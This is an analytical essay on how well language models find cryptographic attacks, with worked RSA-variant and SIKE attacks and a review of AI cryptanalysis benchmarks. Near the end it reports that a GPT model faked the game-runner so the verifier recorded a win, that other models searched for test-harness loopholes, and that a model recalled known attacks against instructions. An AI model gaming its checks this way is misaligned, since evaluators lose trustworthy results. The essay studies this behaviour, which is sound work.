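Several variants of RSA replace φ(N) = (p − 1)(q − 1) with (p² − 1)(q² − 1). One of them, from 2002, computes with Gaussian integers, which are numbers a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i² = −1. Modulo a prime p that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, there are p² different Gaussian integers, and all of them except zero have an inverse. So p² − 1 takes the place of p − 1, and the exponents satisfy

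ed − k(p² − 1)(q² − 1) = 1.

*A new attack on three variants of the RSA cryptosystem* (Bunder, Nitaj and colleagues, 2016) showed how to break this scheme and two others with the same equation when d is small.

Wiener's procedure fails here because it looks for k/d among the convergents of e/N, and e can now be almost as large as N². For example, the primes 47 and 59 from the 1978 paper give N = 2773 and (p² − 1)(q² − 1) = 2208 × 3480 = 7,683,840. With d = 17, the public exponent e is 2,259,953 and k is 5. The attacker is looking for 5/17, but e/N is about 815.

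To repair the attack, one has to ask why N was in the fraction at all. Wiener used it as a public stand-in for φ(N), which the attacker doesn't know. The variant needs a stand-in for (p² − 1)(q² − 1). Call this number ψ. Multiplying it out gives

ψ = N² + 1 − p² − q²,

so N² is close to it. The rest of the argument then runs as before. The gap between the secret fraction and the public one is

k/d − e/N² = (k(N² − ψ) − 1)/(dN²) < k(p² + q²)/(dN²).

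Since e is smaller than ψ, k is smaller than d. If the larger prime is less than twice the smaller, p² + q² is less than 5N/2. The gap is therefore less than 5/(2N). The theorem about convergents applies when the gap is below 1/(2d²), so the attack is certain to work if d < √(N/5).

For N = 2773 this limit is about 23.5, so d = 17 is below it. The first quotients from Euclid's algorithm on N² = 7,689,529 and e are 3, 2 and 2, which give the convergents 1/3, 2/7 and 5/17. Testing k = 5 and d = 17 gives ψ = (17 × 2,259,953 − 1)/5 = 7,683,840, so p² + q² = N² + 1 − ψ = 5690. Adding 2N gives (p + q)² = 11,236 = 106², and subtracting 2N gives (p − q)² = 144 = 12². The primes are (106 + 12)/2 = 59 and (106 − 12)/2 = 47.

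The secret exponent in this variant can be as large as N² rather than N, so a limit near N^(1/2) and Wiener's N^(1/4) both cover exponents up to about a quarter of the full length. Bunder and colleagues improved the attack slightly by replacing N² with N² − 9N/4 + 1, the midpoint of the range in which ψ must lie. For a full-sized e, this raises the limit to about √(2N), roughly three times its earlier value. In their example, with a 28-digit modulus, the 28th convergent revealed a 13-digit d.

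The public stand-in, the estimate of the gap and the algebra that recovers the primes at the end all changed. Euclid's algorithm and the theorem about convergents, which *A variant of Wiener's attack on RSA* (2008) credits to Legendre, stayed the same. Someone who has only memorised "compute the convergents of e/N" would have to rethink the procedure to make these changes, but someone who can follow Wiener's proof needs perhaps a page of algebra. This is more than application in the everyday sense, since the published procedure includes nothing about what to do when it fails, but I think it would be a stretch to call it the discovery of a new method.

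 Bunder and colleagues themselves present the attack as an extension of Wiener's.

The oldest of the three schemes dates from 1995, so the attack took 21 years to appear. The delay is weak evidence of difficulty, because few people studied these schemes. The follow-up work stayed at about the same level. *A generalized attack on RSA type cryptosystems* (Bunder, Nitaj and colleagues, 2017) combined continued fractions with Coppersmith's technique to attack a more general equation. Johannes Blömer and Alexander May had already combined the two for ordinary RSA, so the combination was not new. *A Generalized Attack on Some Variants of the RSA Cryptosystem* (Nitaj, Pan and Tonien, 2019) then improved the result with Coppersmith's technique.

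### How Castryck and Decru broke SIKE

Attacks that surprised the experts make the upper part of the scale easier to judge. In July 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIDH, a protocol that lets two people agree on a secret key while an eavesdropper listens. David Jao and Luca De Feo had proposed it in 2011 as a scheme that might withstand quantum computers. SIKE, the version submitted to NIST, had advanced to the fourth round of the agency's selection process on 5 July.

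SIDH uses elliptic curves. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + x, together with a rule for adding two points to get a third. An isogeny is a map from one curve to another that respects this addition. The curves form a vast network, linked by simple isogenies. As Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022) explains, Alice and Bob start at the same curve, and each takes a secret random walk through the network and publishes only the curve where it ends. Each then repeats their own walk from the other's endpoint. Both arrive at the same curve, which gives them their shared key.

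SIKE hid the walks, so an eavesdropper who saw where Bob started and finished still had to find the route between them. In their slides for the Eurocrypt 2023 conference, Castryck and Decru put the number of operations in the best earlier general attack at about the fourth root of p, where p is the prime that sets the size of the network. In the smallest version of SIKE, p has 434 bits, so this attack would take about 2¹⁰⁸ operations.

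Alice and Bob can repeat a walk from a different starting curve only if they know which directions there match the original ones, so they also publish where their secret maps send two agreed points. Cryptographers had worried about these extra points for years and had used them to break some unusual versions of the protocol, but not SIKE.

Castryck and Decru used the extra points to test guesses. The test depends on a theorem that the number theorist Ernst Kani published in 1997, 14 years before SIDH existed. A pair of elliptic curves forms a two-dimensional object called an abelian surface. These surfaces have a network of their own, and very few of them are pairs of curves. By the counts in Sutherland (2022), *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, a random walk among the surfaces ends at a pair with a probability of only about 10/p, which is practically zero. Kani's theorem gives the exact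 condition for a walk from one pair to end at another.

The attacker guesses the first step or two of Bob's walk and uses the extra points to set up a second walk, among surfaces. If the guess is right, Kani's condition holds and this second walk ends at a pair of curves; otherwise it almost certainly ends somewhere else. The attacker keeps the correct guess and goes on to the next step, recovering Bob's walk a little at a time. In the smallest version, Bob's walk has 137 steps with three choices at nearly every one, far too many routes to try. Sutherland estimates that the attack typically needs about 9/4 tests per step, or roughly 300 in total.

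Kani's condition involves two maps whose degrees, a measure of their size, must add up to a power of 2. Bob's walk of b steps has degree 3ᵇ, so the attacker still has to build a second map of degree 2ᵃ − 3ᵇ, which is hard in general. But SIKE's starting curve has a known map to itself that behaves like the number 2i, and an attacker can use it to easily build a map of any degree of the form u² + 4v². For example, if a = 5 and b = 3, the degree needed is 32 − 27 = 5, which is 1² + 4 × 1². If the needed degree doesn't have this form, the attacker adjusts a and b by guessing another step or using less of the information in the extra points.

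The attack first broke the smallest version of SIKE in 62 minutes. In *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, Castryck and Decru report that later improvements cut this to about ten minutes on a single processor core, and that the largest version takes three and a quarter hours. Damien Robert soon showed that a different starting curve would not have protected the scheme.

### Does recombination take insight?

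Almost every part of this attack was old. Kani's theorem was 25 years old, the formulas for walking among surfaces went back to Friedrich Richelot in the nineteenth century, and Fermat had studied which numbers are sums of two squares. Recovering the secret one step at a time was also familiar. In *Hot Cryptanalytic Summer with Steven Galbraith* (2022), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, Galbraith says that this had always been a natural way to attack the scheme, and that he and his colleagues had done it in an earlier attack on a weaker form of the protocol. Nobody had seen that Kani's theorem could supply the test.

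By the definitions above, the attack was a recombination, as were Wiener's and Coppersmith's. Wiener applied a classical theorem about continued fractions, and Coppersmith used the LLL algorithm, which its inventors had published in 1982 for factoring polynomials. The new principles came from mathematicians who weren't working on attacks. Even the best human work seems to reach the top level rarely, though three famous attacks on public-key schemes are a small sample, and differential cryptanalysis has a better claim to that level.

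Recombinations can also become tools for later work. Coppersmith's method is now a standard tool with its own software. Pope (2023) reports in *Eurocrypt 2023* that the speakers who presented the SIDH attacks were excited about using the same techniques to build new schemes.

A model's attack can show insight even if it only recombines known tools. Castryck and Decru's attack also recombined known tools, and their paper won the best paper award at Eurocrypt. Cryptography Engineering describes the ingredients of the HAWK attack as well known, but that alone doesn't settle how much the model contributed.

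A serious objection is that the insight may lie in choosing the tool. Castryck and Decru told Quanta Magazine that once they had found Kani's paper, the attack followed in one or two days. Thomas Prest, a cryptographer quoted in the same article, said of such breaks that "the hard part is to identify the right new perspective." A model that finds the right perspective by trying everything it has read about may reach the same attack without the judgement that made the human version impressive.

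How hard the choice was for people is disputed. In an IEEE Spectrum report that StatNano (2022) republished, the cryptographer Jonathan Katz guesses that fewer than 50 people understood both the mathematics and the cryptography involved. On that account, the main obstacle was that few people had read both literatures, and a model that has read both has a large advantage that has little to do with insight. But knowing both fields was evidently not enough, because Kristin Lauter, who helped to develop isogeny-based cryptography and had also worked on abelian surfaces, didn't see the connection either. "Shame on me for not thinking about it," she told Quanta Magazine.

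Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale published their own version of the attack a week after Castryck and Decru. Pope calls it independently derived, which might suggest that the idea was within reach by 2022. But it was not entirely independent, since Maino had been working with Castryck and Decru on a loosely related project that used similar ideas, according to a footnote in *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*.

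Broad search would have to pick out valuable combinations as well as produce them. In 2009 Boden judged combination to be the hardest kind of creativity for computers, because a program can produce new combinations endlessly but needs a rich store of knowledge to recognize the valuable ones. Language models now have such a store. Valuable combinations are also easier to recognize in cryptanalysis than in poetry, because a finished attack either recovers the key or doesn't. A reader commenting on Boden's 2010 essay *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center) distinguishes brute-force creativity, such as Edison's trying one filament material after another, from the instinct of an experienced scientist who tries only a few promising options.

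Pure brute force would not get far in finding an attack like the one on SIKE. A solver who knows 1,000 mathematical tools can choose two of them in about 500,000 ways and three in about 166 million, and must still work out how to turn a choice into an attack. Kani's theorem gave no usable test until Castryck and Decru had also found a way to build the second map, so a solver who tried the theorem briefly and saw no result could easily have dropped it. A successful search for such an attack must discard most combinations early and persist with a few that don't work yet, and doing that well is a large part of what people mean by insight.

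Human cryptanalysts also search broadly, but their search is spread over many people and years. Researchers spent 11 years looking for weaknesses in SIDH, and they never published most of their failed ideas. A model's failed attempts can all be logged, so readers can count how many approaches it tried and check whether it dropped the bad ones for good reasons or simply ran scripts until one recovered a key.

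## How well do models solve competition problems with planted weaknesses?

Much of the evidence about AI cryptanalysis comes from capture-the-flag challenges, because contests produce a steady supply of them and a recovered flag proves that the attack worked. In 2025 the best models solved just over half of the challenges in a benchmark built to test AI cryptanalysis. By spring 2026 the best models solved every challenge in an older benchmark that mixed cryptography with other kinds of challenges, but strong human teams could still beat them in live contests.

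### AICrypto and the models of 2025

Wang and colleagues built AICrypto from 135 multiple-choice questions, 150 CTF challenges and 30 proof problems. They tested 17 models released between December 2024 and mid-2025, so the scores are now out of date.

The multiple-choice questions test facts, such as how to compute d from the factors of N. OpenAI's o3 answered 132 of the 135 correctly (97.8%). The best of three doctoral students in cryptography, who had a textbook and up to 12 hours, answered 127 correctly. On the proof problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 85.4% of the marks, compared with 94.0% for the top students who had sat the same exams. Some of the models' mistakes were basic. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that looks random, but several models proposed one that outputs its input twice, which anyone can detect by comparing the two halves.

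The CTF scores were much lower. Within three attempts, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 56% and o3-high (o3 set to reason at greater length) solved 54%. Thirteen of the 17 models solved less than 35%. Human experts solved 81.2%, but Wang and colleagues took that figure from the ten highest-ranked entrants in each contest, so it reflects top competitors more than typical specialists. They also had scoreboards for only 100 of the challenges.

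The models did well on challenges with well-known weaknesses, such as a shared RSA modulus, but struggled with lattice problems, which Wang and colleagues say demand advanced mathematics and creativity. This fits how the attacks differ, since a lattice attack usually has to be built for the specific problem.

Reasoning models did better overall. From the published counts, the 12 reasoning models solved an average of 37% of the challenges and the five general models 24%. The best general model, Claude Sonnet 4 without its thinking mode, solved 31%. The gap is much less consistent when one compares models from the same company:

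| General version | Solved (of 150) | Reasoning version | Solved (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47 | Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 45 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 39 | Doubao Seed 1.6, thinking | 45 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 18 | DeepSeek R1 | 44 |

The test settings may explain why thinking did not help Claude. Wang and colleagues gave it only 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for thinking, while OpenAI's and Google's reasoning models could write about 65,000 tokens per response. The agent format also had every model write out its reasoning before each action, so the general models were reasoning to some extent too. When only the effort setting was raised, scores rose every time, from 51 to 69 challenges for o4-mini, from 46 to 52 for o3-mini and from 74 to 81 for o3.

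### A solved challenge and an abandoned one

The challenge with exponents 71 and 101, described earlier, comes from the 2023 BlueHens contest. o3-high recognised the shared modulus as the weakness and wrote a script that recovered the flag.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's log of a nearly identical challenge records only five of the 100 actions it was allowed: it listed the files, read the program, wrote a script, ran it and submitted the flag. As soon as it had read the program, the model named the common-modulus attack and wrote down the equation for the Bézout coefficients, noting that one of them would be negative. Its script checked that the exponents shared no factor and used SageMath for the arithmetic. The model completed all four steps of applying a template and didn't need to discover anything new.

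Leaving the arithmetic to software matters because models can make calculation errors. On a multiple-choice question with the modulus 187, where models had no tools, GPT-4.1 computed 44² mod 187 as 65 instead of 66. Its result matched none of the options, so it chose "None of the above".

In another log, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to recover a flag hidden in a sum of points on the curve y² = x³ modulo a prime p. Unlike an elliptic curve, this curve has a sharp point at the origin. As a result, adding two points amounts to adding their ratios x/y, which makes the curve useless for cryptography. For example, (1, 1) and (1/4, 1/8) have the ratios 1 and 2, and their sum on the curve is (1/9, 1/27), which has the ratio 3. The model used this to reduce the challenge to a single equation, in which the characters of the flag, each multiplied by a known number, add up to a known total mod p.

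The model could not solve the equation. After several lattice attacks failed, it guessed that the ten unknown characters were all letters of the same case, listed the 11,881,376 possibilities for the first five and looked for matching values of the last five. When that failed, it searched for simple relations among the known numbers, which it called "a common pattern in such CTF challenges". It found none and gave up in the 41st round, writing that it had no further options without a new insight.

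The model's explanation for the failure of its lattice attacks was the number of unknowns. This explanation is implausible, because ten unknowns are few for LLL, which handled 61 rows in Ryan's tests. A mistake in the equation, or in the lattice built from it, seems more likely. In the log, the model looks for a new trick when it should probably have rechecked its work.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models often end up "mechanically applying familiar attack patterns" when a problem calls for analysis. In one challenge, o4-mini-high tried to recover a secret number with an attack meant for numbers with few 1s in binary, without checking whether the attack's conditions held. This is a poor habit when the program's source code would show whether they hold, though trying an attack before checking can be sensible in other cases, as with Wiener's attack.

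Another challenge involves rot13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. This raises or lowers each character code by exactly 13, so a ten-letter text and its rot13 version can differ in only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. An attacker can try each difference with Franklin and Reiter's known attack on related messages. The model instead kept trying standard ways to factor N and never analysed how rot13 related the ciphertexts.

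### Was knowledge or reasoning missing?

A model that keeps trying to factor N may not know the right attack, or may know it but not see that it applies. In *KryptoPilot*, Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested the first explanation with nine hard contest challenges, each based on an attack from a research paper. They gave each challenge to GPT-5.1 in a single prompt, first alone, then with the paper's abstract, and then with the full paper. People checked the reasoning against official solutions, and a language model graded the code against a reference program.

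GPT-5.1 reasoned correctly on two of nine challenges without help, four with the abstract and all nine with the full paper. Its average code score was 9% without help, 13% with the abstract and 50% with the paper. On a challenge called "recovery", the model found the right approach without help but a wrong one after reading the abstract. Even with the full paper, its code scored only 10% and 15% on two challenges, because the model rewrote complicated algorithms from scratch and made subtle errors.

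Liu and colleagues conclude that the model lacked detailed knowledge more than reasoning ability. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that GPT-5.1 could usually follow a published attack when given the paper. It doesn't show that the model could have worked out which paper to look for, because someone had already chosen the right one, which is most of the recognition step. Knowledge was also bound to help because the challenges were built around particular papers. Without the paper, a solver has to rediscover the attack or remember it, and GPT-5.1 did one or the other in two of nine cases.

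KryptoPilot, the agent that the team then built, searches for papers, blog posts and code, with filters that remove published solutions to the challenge. It solved 29 of 52 cryptographic challenges from past university contests, and 26 without the search component. The difference of three could be partly chance, because it comes from single attempts. It also probably understates the value of outside knowledge, because even without search, the agent's standing instructions recommend specialist software such as cuso and list 18 code collections. Running several lines of reasoning in parallel raised the total from 29 to 31.

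The agent's failures again suggest trouble with recognition. It often misidentified the kind of attack needed, for example by treating a challenge that required repeated queries to a server as a fixed set of equations. It also did poorly on attacks that have several stages or build up statistical evidence over many queries. Liu and colleagues class these as problems of strategy, separate from reasoning. Most people would count choosing a strategy as reasoning, so the disagreement is partly about what "reasoning" means.

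Write-ups, the solutions that players publish after a contest, help more than papers because they describe the exact challenge. Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, collected 658 challenges of all kinds, 228 of them cryptographic, and found write-ups for 150. Giving models these write-ups, with the flags removed, raised success rates by up to 64%, a relative gain that would take a model from 25% to 41%. The models still had to turn the write-up into a working attack, and they often failed.

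### Scores in 2026

Cybench, a benchmark from 2024, has 40 challenges from four contests, 16 of them cryptographic by Zhuo and colleagues' count. Anthropic runs 35 of the 40 and reports the results in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later found the attack on HAWK. According to the summary page *Cybench*, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 89% of single attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 96%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview succeeded every time. Since Anthropic omits only five challenges, at least 11 of its 35 must be cryptographic, and both models solved all of those on every attempt. The benchmark no longer distinguishes strong models, and its solutions have had years to spread online.

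The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses harder tasks. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview solved about 93% of AISI's practitioner-level CTF tasks and 73% of its expert-level ones. These figures combine cryptography with other kinds of hacking. Evaluators have since moved on to whole simulated networks, which mostly test a different skill from breaking ciphers. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest simulated network in all 12 runs.

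Live contests are better evidence because nobody has yet published solutions to their challenges. Liu and colleagues entered KryptoPilot in six contests in 2025, and it solved 26 of 33 cryptographic challenges. It solved all 20 challenges in four of the contests, but only four of seven at RCTF and two of six at HITCON CTF, one of the hardest contests. It was the first entrant to solve several of the challenges.

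In contest results from summer 2026, again across all categories, people still did better than AI on the hardest problems. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that in benchmarks by the training company Hack The Box, teams with AI help worked faster, but the top human team solved more challenges. 유 (2026), in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, reports that an AI entrant came 18th in the general division of the Codegate finals in Seoul.

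*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading agents now solve easy and medium cryptography challenges from start to finish, including those based on Wiener's attack and Håstad's broadcast attack. Macaulay's team runs a university's contest programme, and its evidence comes from live contests, its own play and three interviews. The models work out how a published attack applies to the challenge, which players used to do themselves. At recent qualifying rounds, teams with AI help solved some medium challenges faster than any person could have.

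Macaulay and colleagues also say that models still fail to solve hard challenges on isogenies, advanced lattices and custom mathematics. They give no counts, but KryptoPilot's results at HITCON support the claim. Macaulay and colleagues argue that language models fail because they recombine patterns from training data and cannot produce new mathematical logic. This explanation is less convincing, because in the same month Anthropic published its model's attack on HAWK, a lattice scheme. Contest players may have had weaker models, or less time and money per problem, than Anthropic's researchers.

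### How much of this is memory?

Players publish their solutions soon after a contest, so a model's training data may include the answers. Wang and colleagues chose mostly recent challenges, but 115 of the 150 date from 2023 and 2024, early enough that the training data of 2025 models could include solutions. They therefore compared the 85 challenges whose official solutions are online with the 65 others. If memorization had inflated the scores, one would expect better results on the 85, but all 17 models did worse on them. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 47% of the challenges with official solutions online and 68% of the others.

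This makes large-scale copying of official solutions unlikely, but the test is imperfect. Organisers may be more likely to publish solutions to hard challenges, and players may have posted their own write-ups for those without official solutions.

A more direct test is to ask for the flag without supplying the challenge. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gave models only the descriptions of 88 reverse-engineering challenges, in which the solver must work out what a compiled program does. Claude Opus 4.7 produced the exact flag for two of the 27 challenges (7.4%) from picoCTF, a contest for school students, and could only have done so from memory. No model produced an exact flag for any of the 61 university-level challenges.

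Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 also matched at least four consecutive characters of the flag on about a quarter of the picoCTF challenges. This is weaker evidence that the models memorized the flags, because flags often contain jokes about the solution. For example, the flag of one RSA challenge in AICrypto is a version of "Euclid the goat" with digits in place of some letters. A solver who knows the attack uses Euclid's algorithm might guess part of it.

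Benkraouda and colleagues also retested each model on the challenges it had solved, changing only the name or the wording of the description. On the university-level set, Opus 4.7 then failed on about 8% of them, while GPT-5 failed on 30% after renaming and 25% after rewording. Some of these failures would have happened anyway, because each result came from a single attempt, and a model that solves a challenge four times out of five will fail a fifth of its reruns with nothing changed. The models still solved most of the challenges, so remembered names and descriptions can't explain most of their successes. However, these were not cryptographic challenges, and the short program and output given in a cryptographic challenge may be easier to remember than a compiled program.

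A model can also remember a method without remembering the answer. Changing the numbers in a problem does not reveal this, because the method still works. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) therefore edited 279 hard school-competition problems in two ways. A simple edit left the usual method intact, while a hard edit made it fail with only a slight change to the text.

One problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table are sitting in a row. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and 10 of these give three in a row, so the answer is 1/12. In the edited version, the three are chosen in order, and the first must sit beside the second and the second beside the third. There are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. Any of the ten people can be second, and their two neighbours can be first and third in either order, so 20 choices succeed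 and the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the edited version wrong in 10 of 20 trials, and in 3 of those 10 it treated the problem as the original one.

All 18 models did worse on the hard edits. The reasoning model o1-mini scored 95% after simple edits and 78% after hard ones. Memorised methods account for only part of that drop, because the hard edits also made the problems more difficult. Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed 40% of them to memorised methods. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and worked without tools, so these results are weak evidence about current systems.

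The same kind of edit would work well in cryptanalysis. A tester could take a challenge that Wiener's attack solves and replace φ(N) with (p² − 1)(q² − 1), as in the RSA variant described earlier. If a model still computes the convergents of e/N, it is applying the standard attack by rote. Switching to e/N² would show that it either adapted the attack using its proof or recalled the 2016 paper, so the tester would need a less well-known change to tell which.

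### What a planted weakness can show

A model that solves a challenge has recognised a weakness and exploited it with working code. If the challenge is new and no template fits it unchanged, the model must also have adapted a known attack or combined several. A hard challenge based on a paper the model has never seen can even require it to rediscover the paper's result. Contest challenges can therefore test most of the skills needed to find a new attack. The score alone doesn't show which of these skills the model used, so evaluators also need to read the logs.

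A solver knows from the contest format that a weakness exists, that it is probably somewhere in a short program, and that someone has already exploited it. The attack must also run within the contest, which rules out anything that needs 2⁸⁹ operations. Gemini 2.5 Pro used this kind of information when it searched for hidden relations because such challenges often contain them. That was a reasonable guess about how contest authors think, but it would not help against a scheme whose designers had tried to leave no weakness.

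Every challenge in AICrypto has a solution, so a model that gives up has always failed. The format therefore tests persistence but not the decision to stop, which is usually the right one when the target is a well-designed real scheme.

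## How do models break real schemes whose attacks are already published?

Designers of real schemes try to leave no weaknesses, but many fail. NIST has run four open competitions for new standards. Cryptographers submit schemes and try to break each other's, and dozens of the losing entries have been broken by attacks fast enough to run. Fluri and colleagues built CryptanalysisBench, released in July 2026, mainly from entries to these competitions, so a model that breaks one of those entries has found a weakness that nobody planted.

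### How CryptanalysisBench works

The benchmark has 191 tasks, one for each scheme. Of these schemes, 183 come from the NIST competitions: 15 block ciphers, 50 hash functions, 55 lightweight schemes for small devices and 63 post-quantum schemes. The other eight are FEAL-4 (a cipher from 1987), the Korean signature scheme AIMer and six ciphers designed for practical use, such as ChaCha.

Tier 1 contains the 49 schemes with a published attack that runs in reasonable time. NIST had eliminated all of its 47 candidates in this tier by the end of the second round, except SIKE, which reached the fourth. Tier 2 contains the other 142 schemes, for which Fluri and colleagues found no attack fast enough for Tier 1. Agents attack these schemes both at full strength and in scaled-down variants with fewer rounds or smaller keys. A separate challenge set contains seven production ciphers, including AES,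 each with the number of rounds set so that the best known attack needs more than 2⁶⁰ operations.

For each task, the agent gets the scheme's source code and a list of security games, such as key recovery or forgery. It has two hours on an eight-core machine to choose a game and write a script that wins it. The script then has another two hours to win against fresh secrets without further help. Each model attempted every task twice, and one success was enough.

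Agents could use the internet to install software, but the rules forbade looking up the scheme or attacks on it. The team checked the logs and found no such searches. Agents also had the same hint as contest players, that an efficient attack exists. The instructions included this hint even in Tier 2, where nobody knows whether it is true.

### Scores on the 49 broken schemes

All five models broke most of Tier 1:

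| Model | Schemes broken (of 49) | Through a design flaw |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 32 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 29 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 42 | 33 |

The last column is calculated from percentages given by Fluri and colleagues, which are close to 78% of wins for every model. The remaining wins exploited bugs in the reference code, the sample implementation that designers submit with a specification. Fluri and colleagues left these bugs in place because corrected code would no longer be what cryptographers had reviewed. Since the percentages are similar across models, fixing the bugs would lower the scores but probably leave the ranking much the same.

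All five models broke 24 of the schemes, and none broke SIKE, WalnutDSA or Compact-LWE. Only Mythos 5 broke Boole, EnRUPT, Giophantus, HERN & HERON and SNEIK. For these five schemes, it wrote linear algebra code tailored to each scheme, which ran faster than a general-purpose solver.

Three of the eight people who wrote the paper work at Anthropic, whose model ranked first. Anthropic says it helped build the benchmark so others could study how well language models do cryptanalysis. Automatic grading makes the scores hard to skew, but the division into design flaws and bugs depends on how the team read the logs. The comparison leaves out GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 because their safeguards blocked the tests. In November 2026 the AI company MiniMax reported results for an internal model in the same setup, but only for Tier 2.

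### Weaknesses that recur

In the 24 schemes that every model broke, the weakness could be found from the source code alone. Most of these weaknesses belong to a few well-known families.

The most common family concerns authenticated encryption, which hides a message and attaches a tag, a short check value that lets the recipient detect changes. The tag also covers associated data, such as an address, which is sent unencrypted. Suppose a scheme computes the tag by reading the associated data and then the ciphertext, without marking where one ends and the other begins. The associated data 12 with the ciphertext 3456 has the same tag as the associated data 1234 with the ciphertext 56. An attacker who has seen one valid tag can attach it to the other pair, and the recipient will accept it. Similar errors, including tags that ignore the length of the message, allowed forgeries against CiliPadi,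 SIMPLE and FlexAEAD with a single query each.

Another family consists of hash functions whose internal structure is too simple. A hash function usually reads a message block by block and updates an internal state after each block. In Khichidi-1, this state reduces to a single 32-bit word, which has about 4.3 billion possible values. By the birthday paradox, an attacker who hashes about 77,000 random messages has an even chance of finding two that share a state, which the attacker can then turn into a collision.

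CRUNCH has a different fault. It outputs its final state without scrambling it first, so anyone who sees a digest can continue hashing from that state. If a system makes its tags by hashing a secret followed by the message, an attacker can append text to a message and compute the new tag without knowing the secret.

In a third group of schemes, the supposedly hard problem is easy. In SRTPI, a post-quantum encryption scheme, each bit of the message is the sum, modulo 2, of certain bits of the ciphertext and possibly a constant. An attacker can encrypt many messages with the public key, solve linear equations to find out which bits matter, and then decrypt without the private key.

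Four of the 24 shared wins exploited bugs in the code, including an indexing error that leaves message blocks out of the digest and a decryption routine that skips the authenticity check on empty input.

Cryptographers have known for decades that a tag must cover the message length and that a hash function needs a large internal state. A model can find many Tier 1 flaws by checking designs against these rules, even if its training data didn't cover those designs or the attacks on them. When it does this, it is mostly applying a known idea to new code.

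### Different routes to the same break

FEAL-4 has only four rounds and is a standard exercise in differential cryptanalysis. Opus 4.8 recognised the cipher as soon as it had scanned the source code, and noted that it was famous for being broken by this method. Before writing any code, Mythos 5 stated the key fact behind the attack, which is that a particular difference between two inputs to the cipher's round function always produces the same difference between the outputs.

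FEAL-4 adds bytes modulo 256. Flipping the top bit of one byte changes its value by 128, which always flips the top bit of the sum and nothing else. The cipher then rotates the sum by a fixed number of places, so the flipped bit ends up in a known position, whatever the key. An attacker encrypts pairs of texts with the right difference, guesses part of the last round's key, and discards any guess that doesn't lead back to the predicted difference.

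GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 didn't mention the attack. They rewrote the cipher as equations for Z3, a constraint solver (a program that searches for values satisfying given conditions). They added a few dozen chosen texts with their encryptions, and Z3 found the key. This works on FEAL-4 because the cipher is small. On larger ciphers in Tier 2, similar solver runs often failed to finish in time.

Sonnet 5 recalled the differential attack as readily as the other Claude models but decided against it. It reasoned that a solver could handle the round function because it uses only simple operations, and it succeeded with the same approach as GPT-5.5. Counting how often models name published attacks would therefore group Sonnet 5 with Mythos 5, even though Sonnet 5's script is more like GPT-5.5's.

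RVB, a post-quantum candidate from 2017, shows a similar split. It relies on Chebyshev polynomials, a family of polynomials T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on that satisfy

T_r(cos θ) = cos(rθ).

In schemes of this kind the number r is secret, and the attacker sees a number x and the value T_r(x). For example, suppose x = 0.6 and T_r(x) = 0.97847, which are the cosines of about 53.13° and 11.91°. By the identity, r × 53.13° must equal 11.91° or −11.91°, plus a whole number of full turns. The first multiple of 53.13° that fits is the seventh, 371.91°, which is a full turn plus 11.91°, so r is 7. When r is too large to find by trying every value, lattice reduction finds it from sufficiently precise values of the two angles.

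Mythos 5 named the published attack on such schemes, which Bergamo and colleagues described in 2005. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 cited nothing and worked from the identity, which appears in any text on Chebyshev polynomials. These approaches differ less than they seem to, because all three models combined recall with their own reasoning. The 2005 attack is older than RVB, so Mythos 5 still had to see that it applied and adjust it, and the other two models had to work out how to use the identity.

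Recall mattered more on RLCE-KEM, an encryption scheme based on error-correcting codes. Opus 4.8 recognised the scheme, named the published attack by Couvreur, Lequesne and Tillich, and wrote a working version from memory in about 100 minutes. GLM-5.2 looked for a weak random number generator and other shortcuts but never analysed the structure that the attack exploits. One of its searches of the source files returned the line "Filtration attack can break the scheme" from the designer's own analysis tool, but GLM-5.2 ignored it.

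Across Tier 1, the Claude models tended to start from the literature, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 tried a wider range of ideas, including attacks on the test software. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a GPT model replaced the program that runs the games with a fake that reported a win, and the verifier accepted the result. On schemes they failed to break, such as SIKE, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 spent much of their time looking for loopholes of this kind.

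These habits have no obvious relation to ability. GLM-5.2, the weakest model, and GPT-5.5, which tied with Sonnet 5, both rarely cited published attacks.

### Recall that the logs may hide

The instructions told agents to work from first principles and not to try to recall a solution from training, but some evidently recalled one. On Triad, a lightweight scheme, Mythos 5 wrote, "it was broken, known attacks exist. But I must work from first principles". On two other schemes, it wrote reminders to analyse the code and not to recall the known attack.

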